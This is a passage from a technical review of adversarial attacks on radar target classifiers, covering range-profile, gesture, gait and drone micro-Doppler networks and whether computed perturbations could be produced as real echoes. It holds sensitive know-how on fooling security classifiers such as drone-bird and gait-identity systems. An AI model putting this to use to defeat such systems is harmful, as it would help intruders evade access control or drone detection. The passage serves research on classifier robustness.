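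Universal perturbations are also hard to evaluate on this data set, because profiles recorded in quick succession on one flight resemble each other and the test profiles cover nearly the same aspect angles as the training profiles. If a perturbation works on test profiles it was not computed from, it generalises within those flights, but not necessarily to others. A much stronger test would use a flight from another day, with a different approach angle or a different load under the wings.

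According to Gao and colleagues, the ground-vehicle profiles that Huang and colleagues used come from MSTAR, a collection of SAR images from a US research programme that has long been the standard test set for radar image recognition. The processor forms each image by combining echoes from slightly different directions with a Fourier transform. If the image includes phase, an inverse transform along the cross-range axis can recover a series of range profiles. The measurements are real, as the abstract states, but no radar recorded these profiles while tracking a moving vehicle.

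Recovering the profiles from images limits their variety. To separate points 0.3 m apart across the line of sight, about the resolution of the MSTAR images, a radar with a wavelength of 3.1 cm must observe the target over an angle of λ/(2 × 0.3), or 0.052 radians. All the profiles recovered from one image therefore lie within 3° of each other. The profile of a vehicle 7 m across also changes more slowly with angle than that of a 30 m aircraft at a similar wavelength, because a full cycle of interference takes about 0.13°, four times the angle for the aircraft. Both facts should make a universal perturbation easier to find. The range cells around a tank also contain echoes from the ground, while those around an aircraft contain mostly noise.

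Later work has not widened the choice of targets much. Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, again used three types of air target, with 6,000 measured samples, and applied standard attacks (FGSM, PGD and transferred perturbations) to test a defence. Their paper appears to be the only new work on attacking range-profile classifiers since 2024.

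No published attack appears to have used the range profiles of ships, although the measurements of Brient and colleagues would suit one. An attack on their 100-ship classifier would test the method on many similar targets and over a wide span of aspect angles. The errors it caused would have to be counted separately from the classifier's own, because the classifier is right only 64% of the time when it isn't given the aspect angle. If a perturbation reduced that accuracy to 20%, the error rate would be 80%, but the perturbation would have changed at least 69% of the previously correct answers (44 of every 64) to wrong ones.

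## Computing small changes that fool micro-Doppler classifiers

A spectrogram is an image, and many of the networks that classify spectrograms were originally developed for photographs. An attacker has less to adapt than with a range profile because FGSM, PGD and the methods built on them work on spectrograms unchanged. A spectrogram also has more values to change. An adversarial perturbation had a 16-fold advantage over random noise on a 256-cell range profile, and the same calculation gives a 224-fold advantage on a greyscale spectrogram of 224 by 224 points. This assumes the attacker can set every point independently, which is impossible with a real echo because neighbouring points come from overlapping segments of one signal.

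The detailed evidence comes from classifiers of people, most of it from two studies. Both studies change the numbers fed to the classifier, as do Czerkawski and colleagues' tests on daily activities.

### Six hand gestures

In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers meant for a smart home, where a low-power radar replaces a camera and a gesture might switch on the lights. Their data set has 2,347 recordings of nine people making six hand gestures: drumming, shaking, swiping left or right, and turning a thumb up or down. Each recording is a sequence of 50 range-Doppler frames rather than a single spectrogram. Each frame maps echo strength by distance and velocity at 80 by 126 points, for a total of 504,000 values per recording.

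The researchers kept each person's recordings entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This is a harder test than a random split, and their three networks reached only 67% to 74% accuracy. One was a small convolutional network with about 650,000 parameters, and another was a ResNeXt (an image-recognition design) with 8.1 million. The third added a recurrent layer to follow the gesture from frame to frame. The researchers also formed two training groups with nobody in common, so they could imitate an attacker who has recordings of gestures, but not of the people whose gestures trained the target classifier.

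All the attacks were targeted. The main one was the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random starting point. To keep the attacks realistic, the researchers allowed one second of computation per recording, kept every value within the range that occurs in real frames, and rounded the result to whole grey levels. The success rates for the two convolutional networks were:

| What the attacker's surrogate shares with the target | Small network as surrogate | ResNeXt as surrogate |
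|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 100% | 100% |
| Design only, with other people's training data | 79% | 35% |
| Training data only | 35% | 28% |
| Neither | 30% | 19% |

The white-box perturbations were tiny. For ResNeXt, the median L2 size was 0.19, equivalent to changing about 2,300 of the 504,000 values, or under half a percent, by one grey level out of 255. For the small network, the median was equivalent to changing about 8% of the values by the same amount.

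A network that mislabels 26% of unaltered recordings gives any particular wrong label to about 5% of them, so even the 19% transfer rate in the bottom row is a real, though modest, effect. The one-second time limit also lowered some of the rates. ResNeXt takes several times as long as the small network to process a recording, so the attacker gets fewer steps, and part of the gap between 79% and 35% may reflect computing speed. The same limit explains why the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower method that searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that works, did worse than the cruder attack (18% to 54% on transfer). The recurrent layer gave no protection, as perturbations from the two convolutional networks fooled the network containing it 24% to 38% of the time.

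### An attack on the padding

Gestures differ in length, so the software pads shorter ones to 50 frames with copies of a single frame, the median of the whole data set. A swipe to the left, for example, lasts 1.6 seconds on average and fills about 37 frames. Ozbulak and colleagues tried changing only the padding frames.

Each step of this attack follows the gradient towards the desired label but modifies only the three padding frames that have changed least so far. Without this restriction, the changes were concentrated in a few frames and did not reliably alter the label. With it, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on the small network and 74% on ResNeXt. It failed mainly on drumming and shaking, which last about three seconds and leave little or no padding. When the perturbation came from another network, the success rate ranged from 25% to 68% and was higher than the ordinary attack's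 in four of the six combinations. The attack required a larger perturbation, with a median L2 size between 3.1 and 5.6, but the attacker can compute the padding once and reuse it, so the one-second limit no longer matters.

This finding mostly reflects how the networks learned. Every padded recording in training had the same padding, so training never penalised a network for reacting to other content there. Software adds the padding after the recording ends, so no radio signal can reach it. An attacker would need access to the data on its way to the classifier.

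The padding attack also qualifies another result in the paper, that the Carlini-Wagner attack made its largest changes to the frames the networks relied on most. Ozbulak and colleagues measured this reliance by replacing each frame in turn with the median frame and recording the change in the score for the correct gesture. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a network's later layers to mark the parts of the input that support a label, gave its highest values to the same frames. The researchers show the agreement as curves and give no correlation coefficient, but it is clear enough. It is also unsurprising, because an attack designed to make the smallest sufficient change will concentrate on the frames that affect the score most.

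Replacing a padding frame with the median frame changes nothing, because the two are identical, so the replacement test always gives padding an importance score of zero. An attacker can still change the label by altering only the padding. The test finds the frames that a network uses in ordinary recordings but not every place where the network can fail, so protecting only the frames it marks as important would leave the padding open to attack.

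### Passing one walker off as another

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. Step length, arm swing and rhythm differ between people and affect the micro-Doppler signature, so a radar at a door could in principle check who is approaching. An intruder would want the classifier to identify them as a particular person with access, and would probably not have the classifier's parameters. They would therefore need a targeted black-box attack, the hardest of the usual combinations of attacker goal and knowledge. Yang and Yang (2026) aim to improve this type of attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*.

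An ultra-wideband radar that works between 3.1 and 4.8 GHz and sends 368 pulses a second recorded six volunteers indoors. Each volunteer walked towards the radar from 10 m away, or away from it, and repeated this ten times. The processing subtracts the static background, adds up the range cells to get one signal over time, and cuts that signal into one-second pieces. An STFT with a 0.1-second window turns each piece into a spectrogram, a colour image with an 80-decibel scale. The window separates frequencies about 10 Hz apart, which corresponds to a speed difference of 0.35 m/s at this radar's wavelength of 7 cm.

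The data set contains 4,755 such spectrograms, 3,965 for training and 790 for testing. Yang and Yang trained seven networks on it. Four come from photograph recognition (ResNet50, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGGNet16) and three from earlier work on radar signatures of gestures and people (MSF-Net, Deform-DCGAN and MF-CNN). The networks identified the walker correctly in 95% to 99% of the test spectrograms.

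The attack could change each colour value by at most 16/255, in 200 steps of up to 2/255. On a grey scale covering the same 80 decibels, 16/255 would be 5 decibels, about a threefold change in power. That limit is large by radar standards, although the altered pictures look almost the same as the originals.

### Soft labels, corrected gradients and cropping

Yang and Yang start from a momentum method, which adds each new gradient to the sum of the earlier ones so that a single odd gradient cannot misdirect the perturbation. They then address two difficulties. First, spectrograms of different walkers look very similar, so a perturbation meant to make the classifier output "Cindy" may make it output "Bob" instead. Second, the details that distinguish the walkers occupy small regions of the spectrogram, mostly where the arms and legs produce high Doppler frequencies, but an ordinary attack spreads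 its changes over the whole image and fits them to quirks of the surrogate model.

The usual targeted loss, −ln p, takes only the desired name's probability p into account. Yang and Yang add a term built on soft labels, meaning the full list of probabilities that a network gives. They run genuine spectrograms of the target person through the surrogate and average its outputs, which gives a probability t_c for each name c. If m_c is the corresponding probability for the perturbed spectrogram, the loss becomes

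L = −ln p − λ Σ_c ln(t_c) · ln(m_c),  with λ = 0.5

Taking the logarithm of t_c gives the largest weights to the least likely names. Suppose genuine spectrograms of Cindy average 0.90 for Cindy, 0.08 for Bob and 0.02 for Alice. The weights |ln t_c| are then 0.1, 2.5 and 3.9, so Bob and Alice dominate the sum. Even after the perturbed spectrogram scores mostly as Cindy, the term keeps pushing down the scores for Bob and especially Alice. An ordinary soft-label loss, which uses the probabilities themselves as weights, raised average success only from 31.5% to 31.7%, while the logarithmic version raised it to 35.5%.

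The gradient correction works on the direction of each step. The attacker picks another name at random, computes the gradient that would lead towards it, scales that gradient to unit length (call it r) and subtracts it from the gradient for the desired name. With momentum, the update is

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + (∇L − r) / ‖∇L − r‖₂

and each value of the picture then moves by one step against the sign of gₜ₊₁. The perturbation thus heads towards Cindy and away from someone else, and over 200 steps the someone else varies. Leaving the correction out cost two percentage points. Every 20 steps the method also adds some random noise to help the search out of dead ends, which was worth one point.

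Cropping deals with the small regions. After each step, the method finds the connected regions of the spectrogram where the gradient is large, keeps the three with the highest total, and cuts out a rectangle around the peak of each. The more evenly the gradient is spread along the time axis, the wider the rectangle, and the same rule sets its height along the frequency axis. The rest of the spectrogram becomes plain background. The next step has to lower the loss on the cropped spectrograms as well as on the whole one, so the perturbation must work on a fragment of the arm swing without relying on distant parts of the spectrogram. Yang and Yang found that three rectangles did better than one (35.5% against 32.4%) and that a fourth added almost nothing.

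The reasoning resembles that of Xing and colleagues, who cut jamming signals into segments for the same purpose. Here an ablation separates the contributions. The plain momentum attack averaged 20.5%. Adding only cropping raised this to 25.4%, while adding only the soft labels, correction and noise raised it to 30.9%. Combining all of them gave 35.5%, so the gains from the two groups of changes are almost additive.

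### How much of the success is transfer

The new method's average success rate was 35.5%, compared with 28.5% for the best of seven earlier methods, an attack with a dynamic loss. Both averages cover all 49 combinations of surrogate and target, including seven white-box cases in which the surrogate is the target. The new method succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time in those seven cases, which add about 14 points to the average of any method that nearly always succeeds in them.

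Without them, the published matrix of results has 42 true transfers, with an average success rate of about 24.5%. The next best method averages 17.6%. The improvement is therefore as large in percentage points as Yang and Yang report, and larger in proportion, but an attacker who does not have the classifier should expect to succeed about one time in four.

Even this average hides very large differences. A perturbation computed on ResNet50 made ResNet18 return the desired name 71.3% of the time. One computed on MSF-Net did the same to ResNet50 in 2.0% of cases. Grouping the 42 transfers by the origin of the networks gives:

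| Surrogate | Target | Pairs | Average targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | Another photograph network | 12 | 46% |
| Radar network | Another radar network | 6 | 30% |
| Photograph network | Radar network | 12 | 15% |
| Radar network | Photograph network | 12 | 10% |

Most of the success in the bottom row comes from MF-CNN, whose perturbations fooled the photograph networks 21% to 26% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for the other two radar networks. Yang and Yang attribute the pattern to design. Similar networks extract similar features, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the other. Guessing the target's family therefore matters more to an attacker than the choice of attack method. Switching from the next best method to the new one raises the success rate by seven points on average, while attacking a photograph network with a photograph surrogate instead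 of a radar one raises it by 36.

Larger perturbation budgets made the attack succeed more often, but the gains shrank. Average success across all surrogates, including the white-box cases, was about 21% at 8/255, 35.5% at 16/255 and 42% at 32/255. If the attack still always succeeds on its own surrogate at 8/255, its average success on the other models is only about 8%. Random noise had little effect on the perturbations. Adding it to the finished spectrograms left average success unchanged at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels and reduced it to 32.5% at 10 decibels. The noise could not be added to the raw echo because the radar does not give access to it.

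Computing one perturbation for a spectrogram of one second of walking took 1.2 seconds with ResNet18 as the surrogate and 4.9 seconds with DenseNet121. Each perturbation fits only one spectrogram, which is out of date by the time the perturbation is ready. Yang and Yang did not test a universal perturbation, which would avoid the delay.

### Six walkers and overlapping windows

Six people repeated the walk ten times each, giving 60 recordings and an average of about 79 of the 4,755 spectrograms per recording. Crossing 10 m takes seven or eight seconds at normal walking speed, so the one-second windows must overlap heavily, and neighbouring spectrograms are nearly identical. Yang and Yang took test spectrograms at regular intervals from the same series as the training ones. Most test spectrograms will therefore have had a near copy in the training set, which inflates the classifiers' measured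 accuracy.

In a stricter test, the networks were trained on the first eight repetitions and tested on the last two. Accuracy fell from between 95% and 99% to between 72% and 84%, and the dynamic-loss attack's average success rate rose from 36.7% to 46.8%. If the white-box rate stayed near 100%, transfers to other networks averaged about 38%. Ordinary errors explain little of the rise, since a network with 79% accuracy gives a particular wrong label to only about 4% of unaltered spectrograms. The networks are probably less confident about new walks, so a smaller perturbation can change the label. The stricter test deserves more weight than the headline figure because it is closer to how a gait classifier would be used in practice, though it still uses the same people in the same room.

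Having only six people to choose from inflates the success rate of a targeted attack, as with the three aircraft, because one random mistake in five gives the desired name. The data don't show how well the attack would work on a system that had to tell 100 employees apart. Every surrogate also learned from the same spectrograms as its target. When Ozbulak and colleagues kept the model design but changed the people in the training data, success fell from 100% to 79% or 35%. An intruder would first have to record the employees with a similar radar, including the person to be impersonated, because the soft labels need genuine spectrograms of that person.

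A second data set with the same number of people is less informative. It contains 835 spectrograms of volunteers walking, running, jumping, punching, crawling and sneaking. The average success rate on it was 32.1%, against 28.1% for the best earlier method. The paper's detailed matrix for this test is identical to its matrix for the attack without cropping on the walking data. The matrix's average matches the result for the walking data, so the true transfers in this test can't be separated out.

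### What drone classifiers use

The classifiers with the clearest security role distinguish drones from birds. The survey *Securing the Skies* (2025) reports that convolutional and recurrent networks applied to micro-Doppler signatures now dominate radar drone classification. Other methods are still used. For example, *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of UAVs using Radar* (2024) describes one that takes its features from a cadence-velocity diagram.

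Reported accuracy depends heavily on the test. For *Classification of drones and birds using convolutional neural networks* (2020), Rahman and Robertson used 24 and 94 GHz radars to record three types of drone and four birds of prey at 30 to 120 m. They trained GoogLeNet and their own smaller network on spectrograms 0.4 seconds long. On separate flights by a drone and a Harris hawk, the two networks were right 94% to 100% of the time. These results are excellent, but they cover only one drone and one bird at close range. With data from a different 94 GHz radar, accuracy was 95% to 99%, again on a single drone flight.

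White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms*. They recorded drones and wild birds over a long period with two L-band radars overlooking Birmingham, at distances of up to several kilometres, and kept each flight entirely within the training, validation or test set. AlexNet classified 89.7% of the test spectrograms correctly. It recognised 94% of the spectrograms of two large drones with blades about 20 cm long, but only 73% of those of the DJI Mini 2, which weighs 250 g and has 6 cm blades.

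The difference suggests that the network relies on the lines that rotor blades produce beside the echo of the body. The large drones produce three to five pairs of these lines. The Mini's blades are too small to produce visible lines at this wavelength, and its spectrogram looks much like a bird's. A further experiment shows that the network also uses the finer structure of the lines. White and colleagues replaced the large drones in the training data with simulated ones and tested on real flights. The network recognised 83% to 85% of the large-drone spectrograms when the simulation used rotor speeds recorded in flight, but 78% when all four simulated rotors turned at one constant speed, which makes the lines straight and single.

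The same rotors look different at 94 GHz because Rahman and Robertson's radar can only measure speeds up to about 10 m/s without ambiguity. A blade tip moves at 75 m/s, more than seven times that limit, so its echo folds back repeatedly and spreads over the full height of the spectrogram, while a bird's wings produce a slow oscillation near the body.

### From walkers to drones and vehicles

A search of the open literature found no attacks aimed directly at micro-Doppler classifiers of drones or vehicles. Such attacks may still exist, especially in a field with military customers, but the result is consistent with *Securing the Skies*, which calls adversarial robustness an open problem for anti-drone systems. The nearest work concerns other signals. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) presents an over-the-air attack on detectors that pick up a drone's own radio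 transmissions rather than radar echoes. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) describes adversarial radio noise against ultra-wideband radars that recognise obstacles.

Some of what holds for classifiers of people almost certainly holds for classifiers of drones. A white-box attack at the classifier's input should succeed nearly every time, because the networks are of the same kind and the argument that many small changes add up doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Transfer may even be easier, because some drone classifiers reuse publicly available layers. White and colleagues kept AlexNet's convolutional layers as trained on photographs and retrained only the layers after them. Rahman and Robertson froze the first ten layers of GoogLeNet. Anyone can download those layers, so an attacker who guesses the network correctly already has part of the target,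 and in AlexNet's case all of its feature extraction. None of the black-box attackers in the studies of people had that advantage.

The success rates do not carry over. Walkers differ in details, while a large drone produces a set of lines that a bird does not, so a perturbation may have to be larger to change the label. However, with only two labels, any error on a drone classifies it as a bird, which is what the drone's operator wants. Experiments would be needed to show which effect is stronger. The small drone is probably easier to disguise than the large ones, because the network already misses it 27% of the time without an attack, compared with 6% for them.

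Perturbations seem much less likely to transfer between radars than between networks. A surrogate trained on 94 GHz spectrograms learns to recognise an echo that fills the picture, and a perturbation against that feature has no obvious effect on the separate lines of an L-band spectrogram. Yang and Yang trained every network on data from the same radar. A first test could use the two Birmingham radars, which are the same model but differ in power and noise, by computing perturbations on a network trained with one radar's flights and applying them to a network trained with the other's.

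There is less evidence for vehicles. Their micro-Doppler signature comes mainly from wheels or tracks. The top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the vehicle's speed and the point on the ground stands still, so the wheel's echo spreads from zero to twice the Doppler shift of the body. This pattern scales with the vehicle's speed, unlike a propeller's lines, and the signatures of walkers and gestures contain nothing similar. *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers* (Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik, 2025) attacks an automotive radar classifier whose input is a point cloud, a list of separate detections collected over a few frames, rather than a spectrogram.

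## Why a changed input is not yet a changed echo

An attacker who can only alter the target or transmit a signal never touches the numbers that enter the classifier. Between the antenna and the network, the radar compresses the pulse, takes magnitudes, and aligns and normalises the profile, or it computes an STFT and turns the result into a picture. Let g stand for all of this processing and s for the signal that the radar would have received anyway. The network then receives x = g(s). The attacks described so far replace x by x + δ. A physical attacker has to find an additional signal a for which

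g(s + a + n) ≈ x + δ

where n is receiver noise. For many choices of δ no such signal exists. For others it exists but depends on details of s that the attacker is unlikely to know.

In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) worked with simulated SAR images and produced training examples by applying FGSM to the received signal, before image formation. But they measured the trained networks' robustness by the smallest change to the finished image that altered the label, so the final test perturbed the classifier's input rather than the received signal.

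### Normalisation and alignment

Normalisation is the last step before the network, so a change of 0.01 in an input cell represents a fraction of the whole echo's strength. To produce that change, the added signal has to scale with the strength of the echo at the radar. A reflector on the target does this automatically, because its echo weakens with distance at the same rate as the target's. A transmitter's signal travels only one way, so its amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, while the echo's is inversely proportional to the square of distance. A transmitter set to the right relative strength at 100 km will therefore have half the relative strength it needs at 50 km.

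The added energy also lowers the other values in the normalised profile. An attack on all 256 cells lowers them by only about 1.3%, but the ten-cell attack causes a 22% drop in the cells it was not meant to change. A cell with the average value of 0.11 drops by about 0.025.

Alignment moves the target and anything attached to it together, so a reflector on the fuselage keeps its distance from the nose. But the reflector can also change the alignment, because some systems align profiles by their centre of gravity. A reflection with a tenth of the target's energy, 20 m behind the target's centre, moves the centre of gravity by 20 × 0.1/1.1 = 1.8 m, or almost five cells of 0.375 m. In the linear classifier, a one-cell alignment error reduced a perturbation to the level of noise.

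SAR images have the same difficulty in two dimensions. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, note that the vehicles in the MSTAR images are not exactly centred, so a perturbation fixed to certain pixels lands on a different part of the vehicle in each image. They draw a box around each vehicle and position the perturbation relative to it.

### The added signal needs the right phase

Before it normalises the profile, the radar takes the magnitude. *JointHRRP-Net* writes the received signal as the sum of target echo, jamming and noise. Pulse compression is a linear operation, so the three are still a sum afterwards. In range cell d they are complex numbers s_d, a_d and n_d, and the profile records

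x_d = | s_d + a_d + n_d |

Without the noise, this gives

x_d² = |s_d|² + |a_d|² + 2|s_d||a_d| cos φ_d

where φ_d is the phase difference between the echo and the added signal in that cell.

Suppose the attacker wants to lower an average cell from 0.11 to 0.078, the change of 0.032 required by the 80-cell attack on the linear classifier. Adding a signal of strength 0.032 does this only if the signal is exactly opposite in phase to the echo. The same signal raises the cell to 0.142 if it is in phase with the echo, and to 0.115 if it is a quarter of a cycle away. A perturbation computed at the classifier's input specifies only "up" or "down" for each cell, but to produce it in an echo the attacker also needs to know the phase of the target's own return in that cell.

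Phase has no effect in a cell where the target returns nothing, because the cell's magnitude is then |a_d| at any phase. It also has little effect when the added signal is much stronger than the echo. For example, adding a signal of magnitude 0.5 to an echo of magnitude 0.11 gives a magnitude between 0.39 and 0.61, depending on phase. An attacker who can't control phase can therefore create new peaks but can't reliably remove existing ones.

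Some radars reduce the effect of interference. Brient and colleagues used ship profiles from a coastal radar that maps echo strength by distance and bearing, then adds the strengths over a span of bearings. Echoes still interfere within each bearing, but not between bearings.

### Timing and phase tolerances

Pulse compression turns each delayed copy of the radar's pulse into a peak at one distance. To change many cells, the attacker has to send many overlapping copies, each with its own delay, strength and phase. A transmitter that covers the radar's full bandwidth can in principle produce any such combination. A transmitter with only 10 MHz of bandwidth would produce peaks 15 m wide, each covering 40 cells.

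A cell of 0.375 m corresponds to a delay of

2ΔR/c = 0.75 / (3 × 10⁸) = 2.5 nanoseconds

so a copy that arrives 2.5 ns late ends up in the next cell, and one that is 1.25 ns late splits its energy between two.

The tolerance on phase is 50 times tighter. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the phase of an echo reverses when its source moves λ/4, or 7.5 mm, along the line of sight, equivalent to a delay of 50 picoseconds. To keep at least half of the intended reduction in a cell, the attacker must hold the phase to within about 60°, or 2.5 mm.

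Only the source's movement relative to the target matters. If the source is on the aircraft, both signals shift in phase together as the aircraft approaches, and taking the magnitude removes this common phase. Rotation is harder to avoid because it changes the relative phase. If the source is 15 m across the line of sight from the scattering centre it is supposed to cancel, a turn of 0.03° reverses the relative phase. At one degree a second, that takes about 30 milliseconds. If the source is on a separate aircraft that drifts at 1 m/s relative to the target, the reversal takes 7.5 milliseconds.

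The attacker also has to predict the profile, which is sensitive to aspect angle. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) shows three different profiles of one ship, recorded on the same day at very close angles. If the actual profile differs from the predicted one, the predicted phases in the cells will probably be wrong, and the gradient that determined which cells to raise and lower may be out of date.

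### Spectrograms that no signal can produce

With the right bandwidth, delays and phases, an attacker could in principle give the cells of a range profile any values. The attacker can't do the same with a spectrogram because its columns overlap. With a window of 64 samples that advances by 16, each sample of the signal enters four columns. A signal of L samples therefore gives about L/16 columns of 64 frequencies, or 4L complex values, and L suitably chosen values determine the rest.

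Audio researchers encountered this problem when they began editing and generating sound as spectrograms. They call a spectrogram consistent if some signal has exactly that STFT. According to *Consistent ICA* (2020), consistent spectrograms form a subspace with as many dimensions as the signal has samples, and the inverse STFT discards whatever lies outside it. With four-fold overlap, it discards three quarters of the dimensions, so an arbitrary edit keeps on average a quarter of its energy, or half its L2 norm. If an attacker changes a single point, the spectrogram recomputed from the resulting signal shows about a quarter of that change at the same point and smaller changes at neighbouring points.

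The processing used by Czerkawski and colleagues is even more redundant. It computes 128 frequency values from each 64-sample window and produces eight complex values per sample before resizing to 128 columns.

A simple projection test finds out what is left of a perturbation:

1. Apply the inverse STFT to the edited spectrogram to get a signal.
2. Compute the STFT of that signal with the same window and step.
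3. Run the classifier on the new spectrogram, and subtract the original to see the surviving perturbation.

*A Flexible Online Framework for Projection-Based STFT Phase Retrieval* (2023) gives the condition for passing unchanged as X = STFT(iSTFT(X)), where iSTFT is the inverse. The distance between the two sides,

e = ‖ X − STFT(iSTFT(X)) ‖

measures how far an edit is from any real signal. *Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019) uses this projection error to check generated sounds, and warns that a spectrogram can look correct and still be very far from the STFT of any signal.

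Projection can reduce a perturbation's effect more than its size. If a quarter of the gradient's energy lies in the consistent subspace, projecting a single gradient step under an L2 budget halves its norm and cuts the increase in loss to a quarter. Scaling the perturbation back up to the full budget brings the increase to half its original value. A better approach is to compute the gradient with respect to the signal samples, so that every candidate is consistent from the start. *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals* (2025) starts even earlier in the chain, changing the phase of the transmitted waveform from frame to frame so that the receiver computes its spectrogram from a real signal.

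Most classifiers receive only the spectrogram's magnitudes, which makes the inversion ambiguous. L complex samples contain 2L real numbers, while the spectrogram has 4L magnitudes, so most sets of magnitudes match no signal, as *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (2021) notes. The attacker can reuse the phase of the original recording or estimate a phase with an iterative algorithm, which alternately imposes the desired magnitudes and the consistency condition that the spectrogram must correspond to an actual signal.

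Enough of a perturbation can survive conversion from a spectrogram back to a waveform to lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) perturbed spectrograms of music and rebuilt the sound using the saved original phase. They then tested it on a different network, which identifies the genre directly from the waveform. FGSM perturbations cut that network's accuracy from 78% to 28%, although they had only about a hundredth of the power of the music. The network still scored 78% on unaltered music rebuilt the same way, so the rebuilding did not cause the drop.

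The basic iterative method lost more of its effect than FGSM after the perturbed spectrograms were converted back to sound. On the network that classified spectrograms, the iterative method reduced accuracy to 12% and FGSM reduced it to 17%. On the rebuilt sound, accuracy was 34% with the iterative method and 28% with FGSM. The iterative perturbation may have depended more on details that the inverse transform removed, or it may have transferred less well to another network.

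The music attack was easier than an attack on a radar for two reasons. Its window advanced by half its length, so each sample entered only two columns and half of an arbitrary edit could survive. The researchers also had the finished recording and could overwrite it, whereas a radar attacker has to add a signal to an echo that is still arriving. If the classifier uses magnitudes, the signal to add depends on the phase of that echo.

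### Coloured pictures and decibels

Some classifiers, such as the gait classifier that Yang and Yang attacked, take a colour image of the spectrogram as input. To make this image, the radar software converts the signal strength at each point to decibels and looks up the matching colour in a table. A typical table has 256 colours, while the red, green and blue channels can form 16.7 million combinations. An attack that changes the three channels independently therefore produces mostly colours that are not in the table and so correspond to no signal strength. To recover a signal, the attacker has to replace each of these colours with the nearest one in the table, convert it to decibels, and then deal with consistency and phase.

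A published perturbation budget, ε, also gives little indication of how much the signal changes unless the colour table is known. On the illustrative grey scale covering 80 dB, the gait attack's limit of 16/255 came to about 5 dB. Raising a point by 5 dB requires adding a signal with 78% of the existing amplitude, exactly in phase, while lowering it by 5 dB requires one with 44%, in opposite phase. In a colour table such as the widely used "jet", where one channel goes from zero to full over a quarter of the range, the same 16 levels would come to only about 1.25 dB.

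In the dark parts of the spectrogram, the attacker needs very little power to make a 5 dB change, but can't rely on it to last. The power of pure receiver noise at a single point has a standard deviation of about 5.6 dB, so the values there will be different in the next recording.

### Optimising over delays, phases and angles

The standard remedy for all these uncertainties is expectation over transformation, the averaging over random distortions that also helps with a small shift in a range profile. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for objects that a camera photographs from many sides. For a radar, the attacker would look for the signal a that solves

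max E [ J( g( s_θ + e^{jφ} a(t − τ) + n ), y ) ],  with ‖a‖ ≤ ε

Here s_θ is the target's echo at aspect angle θ, τ is the timing error and φ is the phase error. The average covers all the values of θ, φ, τ and n that the attacker thinks possible. The formula includes the processing g, so the result accounts for alignment, normalisation and the overlap of STFT windows.

With cameras, the method has worked on real objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard network labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. The network also labelled a baseball as an espresso, the intended label, in 59 photographs.

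Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions. Their average L2 change per pixel was about 100 times as large for simulated three-dimensional objects as for flat pictures, though the two experiments chose the size of the perturbation differently. If the perturbation size is fixed, the success rate falls instead. When Xing and colleagues optimised jamming signals over delays, noise and phase rotations, average white-box success dropped from 93% to 85%, while success on other networks rose from 44% to 67%.

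Xing and colleagues' perturbations tolerated distortion very well when the team shifted the finished signals by up to 30 of their 2,000 samples and rotated the phase by any angle. The success rate of earlier attacks fell to about 72% at some settings, while that of the new attack stayed at 100%. The team selected the 256 test signals because the attack already worked on them, so only the absence of a decline is informative. They also counted only signals that the network still recognised under the same distortion without the attack. This precaution is sensible because small time shifts alone reduced the accuracy of two networks tested by Czerkawski and colleagues from 86% to 76% and from 89% to 77%.

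Xing and colleagues' result gives only limited support for an attack on range profiles. Their perturbation is transmitted with the attacker's own jamming signal, and the phase rotation applies equally to both. A range profile discards such a common rotation anyway. The difficulty for an attacker is the phase between the added signal and the target's echo, which their experiment doesn't vary. They also designed the perturbation to leave the output of pulse compression almost unchanged, so it would have little effect on a classifier that uses that output.

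If the relative phase is completely unknown, a weak added signal changes a cell by only about |a|²/4|s| on average, because the increases at some phases largely cancel the decreases at others. To raise a cell of 0.11 by 0.032 on average, the attacker needs a signal of about 0.113 instead of 0.032, or 12 times the power. On any one occasion, the cell could still end up almost anywhere between zero and 0.22. No added signal, however strong, lowers the cell on average. An optimisation over all phases will therefore tend to produce a few strong peaks, preferably in empty cells, rather than many small changes.

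### A scale of evidence

How much an experiment says about a real radar depends mainly on where in the chain the perturbation enters.

| Level | What the experimenter does | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Edited input | Changes the numbers that the classifier receives | Whether any echo could produce them |
| Simulated echo | Adds a modelled reflection or signal before the processing | Errors in the models, hardware limits, unexpected conditions |
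| Transmitted signal in a laboratory | Sends a signal or places an object in front of a real receiver | Long distances, moving targets, an unknown radar |
| Test against a working radar | Uses a real target and a radar with its normal processing | Other radars, targets and conditions |

The word "physical" in a paper's title does not reliably indicate the level of its attack. Lemeire and colleagues, with full knowledge of the network, optimised the positions of four corner reflectors over unknown viewing angles and fooled a SAR classifier in 69.1% of cases. Like others in the field, they call this a physical attack, but they state that all such evaluations are still simulations. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and Mao, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-physical" for attacks that apply a scattering model to the finished image but not to the process that forms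 it. These attacks rank just above edited inputs, because the perturbation looks like a reflection but has not gone through the radar's processing.

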